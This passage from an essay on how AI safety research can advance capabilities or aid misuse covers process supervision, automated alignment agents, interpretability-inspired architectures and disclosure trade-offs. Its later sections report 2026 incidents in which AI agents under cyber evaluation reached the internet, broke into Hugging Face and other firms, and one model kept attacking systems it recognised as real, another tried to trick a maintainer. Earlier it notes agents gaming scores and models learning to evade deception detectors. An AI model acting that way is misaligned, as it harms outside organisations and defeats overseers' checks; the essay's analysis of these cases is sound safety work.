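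*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* claims that small gains made early compound into large ones later. That depends on how progress grows. A commenter pointed out that if it is exponential, compounding makes no difference to the time saved. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 10% saves about seven weeks whether it comes early or late, because the field would have taken that long to gain 10% anyway.

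Another commenter thought the claim might hold if growth is faster than exponential. In one simple model, where the growth rate is proportional to capability, a 10% gain cuts the time left before capability becomes infinite by one eleventh. That is a year if 11 years remain, but only a month if 11 months remain. The critics may therefore be right about timing, but only if advances in AI speed up further progress strongly enough.

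These calculations treat the field as a single developer. As with Alder and Birch, a leader could widen its lead by keeping the method to itself, in this case by up to 2.4 months.

### Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning

Safety researchers have also changed what a reward model judges. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to recognise good solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final result is right, while process supervision gives feedback on which steps are right. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) states the difference more formally. If the steps of a solution have rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_H, process supervision reveals each reward, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum.

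A student whose two errors cancel out gets full marks under outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer, but loses some under process supervision, which checks each step. AI models also often reach correct answers by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues therefore saw safety advantages in process supervision, since it is easier for people to interpret and rewards the model for reasoning they endorse.

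Hired workers labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each test problem. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, multiplied the estimates for each solution, and chose the solution with the highest product. One doubtful step could therefore rule out an otherwise convincing solution. For example, a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.41 overall, while one whose three steps all score 0.8 gets 0.51 and is preferred.

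With process supervision, the reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from a difficult mathematics benchmark. On recent science and mathematics exams, accuracy was 72.9% with process supervision, 63.8% with outcome supervision and 61.3% when the most common answer was chosen. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, and process supervision still gave better results. An earlier study had found little difference between the two methods on school arithmetic, which suggests that the advantage depends on the difficulty of the problems, the amount of feedback or the model.

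Lightman and colleagues described their result as a negative alignment tax, because the method they considered safer also performed better. They also published the 800,000 human labels, so a competitor could use them without paying for the labeling.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, goes further and treats OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, as the strongest evidence that rewarding each reasoning step improves both capability and safety. It notes that o1 did four times better on a difficult jailbreak test. But the post does not establish that OpenAI rewarded o1's individual steps, and it does not compare a version trained that way with one that wasn't.

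The 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues shows that process supervision helps to pick out good solutions, but not that safety research gave rise to reasoning models. They used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to improve the reasoning of the model that wrote them. They also had no simple way to automate the labelling of steps, whereas a computer could check the final answers. A developer with many problems that can be checked this way might find it cheaper to reward correct answers and let the model work out its own steps. Whether process supervision led to reasoning models is hard for outsiders to settle, because companies are secretive about their models' reasoning.

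### Automated alignment researchers

Safety research may now be producing a more general tool, AI agents that do research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct one fault at a time in a small language model. The ten faults included deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to jailbreaks.

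Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result. The agent then posted its findings for the other four to read, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmark questions.

The agents tried to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each, the score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

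share achieved = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a safety score from 60% to 80% therefore achieves half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that achieves 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on the third scores 0, which is lower than the 0.2 scored by a method that achieves 0.2 on all three. This discouraged the agents from fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

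For all ten faults, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then compared the agents' work with 30 proposals for seven of the faults, written by 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

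That comparison favours the agents because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Cost may matter more than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour for model access, not counting the computation for its experiments, and a human researcher was paid $150.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had undergone Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults, so the results do not show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

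Little in Chen and colleagues' procedure is specific to safety. An agent that proposes a training method, tries it and reads the score could do the same with mathematics tests in place of deception tests, though the researchers did not test whether their agents could do capability research. They rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but had no rule against methods that made it more capable. They also published their code, which a competitor could adapt.

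This would have limits. Half an hour of training on a small model is very different from the expensive experiments behind the strongest systems, and a method that reduces one fault may be easier to find than one that makes a model better at everything. But the same limits apply to safety, where they may be worse. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to appear only when agents work for days, and they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

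Answers to some safety questions cannot be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. An incorrect proof that a model is safe could go unnoticed for longer than a training method's failure to improve the model's performance in mathematics. Agents built for alignment research might therefore be more useful for improving capabilities than for solving the hardest parts of alignment.

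Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, trying for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation itself.

### When safer AI is also better business

Some people see a gain in AI capabilities as a reason to welcome a safety method. *The case for a negative alignment tax* assumes that nobody can stop companies from building ever more powerful AI, because there is too much money in it. A method with a negative tax, meaning one that improves capabilities, can reach even developers who don't care about safety, as RLHF has, according to the post. The ideal method would prevent catastrophe and make systems so much better that no serious competitor could do without it.

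Ouyang and colleagues had made a more modest version of this argument in 2022, warning that developers might not adopt a method with a high alignment tax. The forum post also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which researchers found that alignment training improved large models but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse. A method that worsens small models in early tests can therefore improve larger ones later.

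The post reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work than they were. The results show what alignment researchers accept, though people who do this research for a living may be inclined to view its side effects favorably.

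A commenter under the post objected that a method can be profitable even if its safety component is not. RLHF rewards whatever the raters like. If a company told them to reward helpful answers and ignore harm, its model would probably be no less capable, and customers might like it better because it refused them less often. Suppose that training for helpfulness adds 10 points to a product's appeal and training for refusals subtracts 2. Together they add 8, so the method has a negative tax, but a company that leaves out the refusal training gets all 10. Usefulness can improve without refusals, as it did with InstructGPT, which was more useful than GPT-3 but still obeyed harmful requests.

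The post replies that the capability gain is integral to some methods, and that RLHF affects far more than refusals. The gain is integral to making a model generally willing to do what its user asks, but less so to making it refuse to help with a poisoning, where the user's interests conflict with everyone else's. A leading developer that publishes such a method can expect rivals to adopt the parts that sell, but not necessarily the rest.

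Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could improve AI on average while a safe version of the most powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. Engineers might find ten methods that make chatbots safer and better, and still need an eleventh, costly one to make a far more powerful system safe. The post accepts this distinction and does not recommend advancing capabilities before methods exist that can make the powerful systems safe.

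## Interpretability research and the design of better models

Human-feedback training changes a model directly. Interpretability research only explains one, so any gain in capability depends on what people do with the explanation. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 forum post by two safety researchers, describes three ways this could happen:

- Someone tries to make a model easier to understand and finds that it also works better.
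- A finding about existing models gives someone an idea for a better one.
- Interpretability tools speed up ordinary development, for instance by showing engineers whether a model has learned a particular concept, so that they can adjust its training sooner.

The two researchers knew of no attempt to make a model more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But they knew of two recent capability papers whose authors confirmed that an interpretability finding about "induction heads" had been a core motivation. The papers introduced two new language model designs, H3 and Hyena.

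### Induction heads

Most language models are Transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A Transformer's attention heads let each token draw on information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, studied attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. The researchers hoped that understanding models' internal structures would help people fix safety problems and anticipate new ones.

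Suppose a text begins "Dr Halloran examined the patient. Then Dr". One attention head has already stored with each token a record of the one before it, so "Halloran" carries the record "Dr". At the second "Dr", an induction head finds the token with that record, "Halloran", and makes the model more likely to predict it next. This works even if the name was not in the model's training data, because the same rule applies to any pair of tokens.

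Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads, besides repeating names, are also important to in-context learning. This is a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later tokens more accurately, and to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They measured it by comparing a model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. Early in training, in-context learning improved abruptly, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the models so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

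For large models they had only correlational evidence, which they called preliminary. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported a more direct test on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models did no better than chance at learning an artificial sequence, and the largest did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Even 3 billion parameters is small for a language model, but the basic finding has held up.

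### From a finding to a test

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every other. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the number of comparisons from 1 million to 4 million. Researchers have long looked for something cheaper, such as a state space model, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary, or "state", of fixed size:

new state = A × (old state) + B × (current token)

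output = C × (new state) + D × (current token)

The model learns the numbers in A, B, C and D. The computation needed to train it is roughly proportional to L log L, where L is the length of the text, so doubling the text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens multiplies the computation by about 2.2, instead of the 4 that quadratic growth would give. But these models were worse than Transformers at predicting language, and it was not obvious what they lacked.

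In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the answer with two small tests. In the induction-head test, a model sees a string of symbols in which a special marker appears twice, the second time at the end. The model must then give the symbol that followed the marker the first time. Associative recall is similar, but the model must remember several pairs. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the right answer is 2. Fu and colleagues chose these tests because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most of a Transformer's in-context learning.

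Existing state space models did badly, which suggested that they could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens far apart. Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do both:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three sets of numbers computed from the input. In the recall example, the short memory still holds "a" when "2" arrives, so the inner multiplication lets "2" into the long memory. The "2" stays there until "a" returns at the end, when the outer multiplication lets it out.

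The table compares H3 with a Transformer and two earlier state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
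|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 nearly matched the Transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat it. The hybrid's result is less impressive because a GSS hybrid with two attention layers also beat the Transformer and came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. Without attention, H3 had beaten GSS by 3 points. The gap probably shrank because attention layers can do the recall themselves, which leaves less for H3's design to add. The tests also predicted performance on language imperfectly, since S4D did better than GSS on both tests but slightly worse on web text.

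Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for a comparable Transformer. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of its size. The speed came from state space models, which are older than the work on induction heads.

### Hyena

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, set out to replace attention entirely, and drew on interpretability research in two ways. First, work on induction heads was part of the evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which suggested that a substitute requiring less computation might be enough. Second, they used a larger set of small tests drawn from this research, including harder versions of associative recall with longer sequences and more symbols. Each test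 took at most a few minutes on ordinary hardware, so the researchers could try many designs before training a language model.

The tests helped them to identify three properties of attention that seemed to matter:

- What the layer does depends on the input.
- It can connect any two tokens, however far apart.
- The number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text.

Hyena gets these properties from two cheap operations in alternation. One mixes information from all earlier positions, with a learned weight h for each distance. The other multiplies the result by numbers x computed from the input:

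new value at position t = x(t) × [h(0) × old value at t + h(1) × old value at t−1 + h(2) × old value at t−2 + …]

H3 is a special case of Hyena with two rounds of this process. Hyena differs mainly in allowing more rounds and using a small neural network to produce the weights. On a recall test with 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model answered correctly 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an H3 model.

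With 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text about as well as a Transformer of the same size (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) and needed nearly 20% less computation to train. In a comparison of smaller models, it saved almost no computation. It was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but slower on short ones. Poli and colleagues did not train a language model with more than a billion parameters, so these results do not show that Hyena would match the largest Transformers.

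In a blog post about Hyena, Poli and colleagues wrote that it "would not have been possible without" several lines of earlier research. They listed advances in models for long sequences, new ways of producing the weights, and "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", including that of Olsson and colleagues. They did not say how much the interpretability research contributed.

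### How much the case shows

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post by Wache, presents H3 as a real example of how understanding a system can help people improve it, which had until then been mostly a theoretical worry. Wache thought H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because this type of architecture was unlikely to become the best available. But the example made Wache take the dangers of publishing interpretability research more seriously. Wache also thought that AI alignment probably depends on interpretability and that secrecy would do a lot of harm, and was left unsure whether publishing is worth the risk.

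A commenter replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Researchers had credited interpretability for earlier capability advances, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models. He said that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow, with exceptions such as attention and the "skip connections" that carry information past a layer unchanged. Because so few ideas last, a run of failures is weak evidence about the next idea, and a single success could have a very large effect.

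It is also hard to know whether Fu and colleagues would have designed H3 without the work on induction heads. They took associative recall from a 2016 paper, published six years before the Anthropic study. Even without knowing how Transformers succeeded at it, they could have noticed that state space models failed. The explanation of induction heads gave them a reason to think that success on such a simple test would carry over to real language, which may have saved them some time. I therefore consider H3 good evidence that interpretability can contribute to a new design, but weak evidence that it made the design possible.

 

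The case provides little evidence about whether a rival gains more than a leader from published research. Anthropic published its study in March 2022, and a group based mainly at Stanford had used it by the end of December. The group then published H3, so Anthropic could use the design as easily as anyone else. If Anthropic would otherwise have developed such a design privately, it lost whatever advantage that might have given it.

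### What became of the architectures

Other designs soon overtook H3 and Hyena. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a state space model in which the current token determines what is kept in memory. On a test of copying selected tokens and ignoring the rest, Mamba's layer scored 99.8%, while a Hyena layer in the same architecture scored 28.4%. Mamba also scored perfectly on the induction-head test. But its memory has a fixed size, so it cannot reproduce an arbitrarily long passage word for word, which a Transformer can do in principle.

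Together AI, a company that sells computing services for AI, combined parts of Hyena with parts of Transformers in a model called StripedHyena. The company claimed that the model achieved better quality than Transformers for the same amount of training computation. The use of Transformer parts suggests that Hyena had not made attention unnecessary, which fits Wache's forecast. But companies disclose little about the design of their leading models, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these models use ideas from this work.

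The tests have outlasted the first models built to pass them. *Geometric SSM* (2025) still uses the induction-head test to compare architectures, and adds a version in which the model must recognise a sequence of several tokens instead of a single marker. Counting only successful architectures can miss how a good test continues to help designers.

### Soares's argument about success

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares accepts that interpretability has done little for capabilities so far. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he argues that this will change if the field succeeds. He expects that researchers who understood AI well enough to make a real difference to safety could also make it substantially more capable, and that the capability gains would probably come first. He therefore thinks researchers should start keeping their work private before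 they reach that point, while sharing it freely within a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use it to advance capabilities. He thinks it is much more important, however, to stop publishing direct capability research.

Some commenters replied that interpretability had no record of producing such gains. One had seen only two papers that used it to improve language models, both from the same lab, and thought most progress came from trying changes and keeping those that worked. But he had since heard an argument that researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas as models, and therefore trial and error, become more expensive. The short tests behind Hyena are an early example of how researchers might save money.

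The record is weaker evidence against Soares than it looks, because his claim is about what happens after the field succeeds. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* similarly argues that interpretability may have contributed little to capability because it is still too far behind the best models to contribute much to anything. One researcher quoted in the post thought that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2, a 2019 model. He expected that understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

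Under Wache's post, another commenter argued that interpretability had produced as few lasting gains for alignment as for capability. The main exception he knew of was "activation addition", which changes a model's behaviour by adding chosen numbers to its internal calculations. He also thought capability researchers would benefit more from any general discovery, since their problems are easier and more people work on them. He preferred research aimed narrowly at models' values.

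A good reply to the claim that general discoveries must favour capability is that an easier problem does not necessarily benefit more from a new idea. If engineers already have ten ways to make a model faster, an eleventh may add little, whereas the first workable way to detect deception could be very valuable. Narrow research may also miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. These points do not show, however, that general discoveries favour safety.

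Another objection to Soares is that secrecy would hinder interpretability research more if the work is mainly building software tools than if it is mainly a search for one great insight. A small group might find such an insight in private, but tools improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and fix them. The commenter who made this argument would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models and actually did so. That trade is attractive only if people use what they see to make models safer, and not just to make them work better.

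### Interpretability in training

The aims of improving safety and capability overlap most when developers use interpretability to train a model. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Neel Nanda, who contributed to the work on induction heads, said he expected that combining interpretability with RLHF could easily improve both capability and alignment, and that he thought it important to try.

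Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives a dose confidently when its internal calculations show that it is unsure. Raters who see only the answer may reward its confidence. A developer with a tool that detected this uncertainty could instead reward the chatbot for admitting it. The chatbot would be more honest and customers could rely on it more, so even a competitor that cared nothing about safety would want the tool.

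Nanda also warned that training might teach the model to defeat the tool, leaving the same faults in a form that is harder to find. In the example, the chatbot could keep bluffing while its internal calculations no longer looked uncertain to the detector. The post also warns that developers may train their models to pass published tests for deception, and that the models may still deceive people in ways those tests do not cover. It suggests withholding some tests so that they stay informative, which is a reason for secrecy even if the tests would give a rival no new capability.

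Stephen Casper, another researcher quoted in the post, pointed out that many techniques for making models easier to understand also make them worse at their tasks. A competitor has little reason to copy these techniques, and Casper thought it might be especially important to publish them.

Nanda's 2023 claim was a forecast, and testing it would require a comparison like the one Ouyang and colleagues made for RLHF. Developers would also need a second check for the fault, one not used in training, to tell whether the model had improved or had only learned to avoid detection by the tool.

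## When safety research helps someone do harm

A competitor that copies an interpretability tool usually wants a better product. People who want to hurt others can also find uses for safety work. In the case of a pharmacy's chatbot, it could help a poisoner in three ways:

- Disclosure: testers publish a question that gets the chatbot to name a lethal dose.
- Reversal: the poisoner takes a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations and uses it to look for them.
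- Bad aims: the poisoner owns the pharmacy, and engineers have trained the chatbot to do whatever its owner says.

Keeping findings private helps most against disclosure. It does little about a poisoner who already owns the chatbot.

### Hazards found by testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer. In adversarial testing, people try to make a model misbehave, for example by looking for ways round its refusals. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Testers often switch off the usual safeguards first, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. A thorough evaluation can therefore produce working attacks and a list of the safeguards that failed, which would help an attacker much more than the final score would.

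Tests of whether a model could help with a dangerous biological experiment can themselves be sensitive. They need hard questions with correct answers, and those answers may be what testers hope the model doesn't know. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, covers related knowledge instead of the most dangerous details, and sensitive material was removed before it was published. A laboratory can also keep its questions private and publish only the scores, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions were any good.

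Whether to publish research about a hazard depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that attackers gain only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. Publication helps moderately capable attackers most, because they can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, a solution exists, and people adopt it.

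To take invented numbers, suppose that a tester finds a flaw in some software and that 100 people would like to exploit it. Ten of them will find it themselves, 30 could use it if they read about it, and 60 couldn't use it at all. A rough measure of the danger is:

danger = attackers who can use the flaw × share of computers still vulnerable

If the tester says nothing, 10 attackers can exploit the flaw on every computer, so the danger is 10 × 1 = 10. If she publishes, all 40 capable attackers can exploit it, but if owners fix 95% of the computers, the danger falls to 40 × 0.05 = 2. If they fix only half, it rises to 20. Publishing reduces the danger only if owners fix more than 75%. But if 35 of the 40 attackers would have found the flaw anyway, fixing just over 12.5% is enough, because secrecy would have stopped only five of them.

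Disclosure tends to work well for software because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003, which could be fully fixed only by replacing the systems. Biological viruses can be even harder to defend against, since some, such as HIV, have no vaccine. A biological finding may therefore help attackers without giving defenders a remedy, which is a good reason to be more secretive about biological evaluations than about most cyber ones.

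Anyone can claim that attackers would have found something anyway, but the claim is hard to check. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. The replication was decent evidence of what people with the students' skills could do, but little evidence about spammers who couldn't train a model themselves, and publishing it gave those spammers a finished model.

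Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for setting common rules, but a company deciding alone still has to consider competitors who don't follow them.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several safety tests harmed outsiders without anyone misusing the results. The most serious was a set of cyber evaluations at OpenAI in July, in which AI agents with reduced safeguards had to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into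 a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Most agents already had the answer that OpenAI's scoring program required, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

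Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's monitoring detected the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warnings.

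OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In the most serious incident, a model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real business data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and a third broke into a company's application.

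The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal test model, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That assessment is fair for the internet connection, but less so for Opus 4.7's behaviour.

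After the incidents, OpenAI isolated the main model involved, delayed some of its largest training runs and tightened its monitoring. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training.

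Government testers have had similar trouble. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent, without being told to deceive anyone, tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (Geo News, 2026), none of the victims had noticed, and the AI companies themselves reported every case.

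These incidents are a strong argument for disclosing that something has gone wrong. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic might not have looked without OpenAI's announcement. The two victims it was initially able to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The case for publishing the details is weaker. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations, and promised to release one with light redactions. Its models had used basic techniques that human attackers already know, so hiding the techniques would protect few people, though hiding the victims' particular weaknesses could protect the victims. OpenAI's agents exploited some previously unknown flaws, and keeping those secret is more useful, at least until someone fixes them. OpenAI told one software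 supplier about a flaw in early July, about seven weeks before it published its account.

### A toxicity model run in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to design drugs, and its software normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to give a talk on how such technology could be misused, which the company's researchers had never thought about. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues made the software look for toxic molecules instead, and published the result in 2022.

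In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Ekins reports in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that they included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, but did not show that these molecules were toxic. Someone with the full list would still have to choose a molecule, make it, and find out whether the prediction was right. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. An attacker able to make a new agent could presumably make a known one, with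 much less doubt about whether it would work. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily someone could use a protective tool for harm than of how much the tool would help a poisoner.

The researchers left out details of their approach, and the Swiss laboratory approved the paper before they submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut more. These cuts may not have stopped a skilled attacker, because the company had built its software on programs similar to ones anyone can download. The warning reached people who could act on it. Ekins lists discussions with the White House, an invitation to an international workshop on chemical weapons, and a call from the FBI. He still asks whether the paper should have been published.

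Toxicity prediction is a drug safety tool, but some AI safety tools might be reversible in the same way. A program that scores a model's answers for deception helps developers train the model not to deceive, and someone else could use the same scores to train it to deceive. Chen and colleagues studied automated researchers that had scores for ten such faults, but did not test whether these agents could make the faults worse.

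Shevlane and Dafoe give the less direct example of a published design for a detection system, which can help an attacker avoid detection. They also discuss Grover, a language model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so that people could learn to guard against it. A spammer wouldn't have had to reverse Grover to misuse it, since it already wrote fake news. The researchers first gave the largest version only to other researchers who asked for it, but released it to everyone several months later.

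### Obedient systems and bad principals

Guest and colleagues use "principal" to mean the person or organisation with which a system is aligned. They point out that better alignment is harmful if the principal wants to misuse the system. This "bad principal problem" can arise without anyone breaking a safeguard or learning a secret.

Suppose a government uses AI to censor private messages. The system misses half the messages it is meant to block, and sometimes blocks orders from the government's own ministries. Training it to follow instructions more reliably would correct both faults. Likewise, an army planning an invasion would hesitate to use drones until someone made them reliable enough not to attack its own troops. In Guest and colleagues' terms, alignment makes the system more helpful to a bad principal and reduces the principal's risk in using it.

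This does not apply to every kind of misuse. A customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot for help with a poisoning is a user, not the principal, because the pharmacy controls the model. A chatbot that is better aligned with an honest pharmacy is more likely to refuse. But anyone who has a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) can align a copy with themselves. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that removing most of a language model's safety features took only consumer-grade computers and a few hundred dollars. Whoever did this would keep most of the benefit of the training that made the model helpful.

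Like InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-4 was helpful but obeyed harmful requests. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and later trained it to avoid harm. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the early version suggested assassinating leaders in the field, whom it named. OpenAI did not release that version, and nobody has suggested that the company planned to.

There is less evidence of bad principals using such systems. Guest and colleagues describe how totalitarian governments might use aligned AI for mass surveillance or to entrench their power, but do not document a case. CERT-In found in its investigations that criminals had used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. Attacks that once took days now took a few hours. The tools evidently did what the attackers wanted, but it is unclear from CERT-In's findings how much of this was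 due to alignment research and how much to greater capability.

A censor would probably get obedient AI without help from safety researchers, because nearly every company wants its products to follow instructions. Withholding alignment research would therefore be a weak defence, except perhaps for unusually effective methods that others were unlikely to discover. Guest and colleagues concentrate on keeping powerful systems away from malicious people. They suggest licensing developers, controlling large computing clusters, and protecting model weights better. Companies can let the public use a model through a website without handing over the weights.

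These measures require someone to decide who is malicious, which is easier with a criminal gang than with a government. A principal can also cause harm while trying to act ethically and legally, as Guest and colleagues acknowledge, and a licensing office cannot reliably identify such principals in advance.

### Restricted access to cyber models

AI companies have tried something similar with their strongest cyber models. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos Preview, only to selected technology and security firms and ruled out a public release. The idea was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

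OpenAI followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer sensitive security requests than the company's general models. According to The News International's *OpenAI unveils restricted cybersecurity AI model after Anthropic Mythos*, OpenAI offered it to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, some of whom may have to let the company record how they use it. In September, OpenAI announced a broad release of its next flagship model, Astra, but reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

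Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. This is close to the best case for defenders in the calculation above, because they get the knowledge first and can send the fix to many users at once. Some older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly, so attackers might well have discovered some of them without Mythos. Unauthorised users also got past the restrictions on Mythos with the help of information from a data breach.

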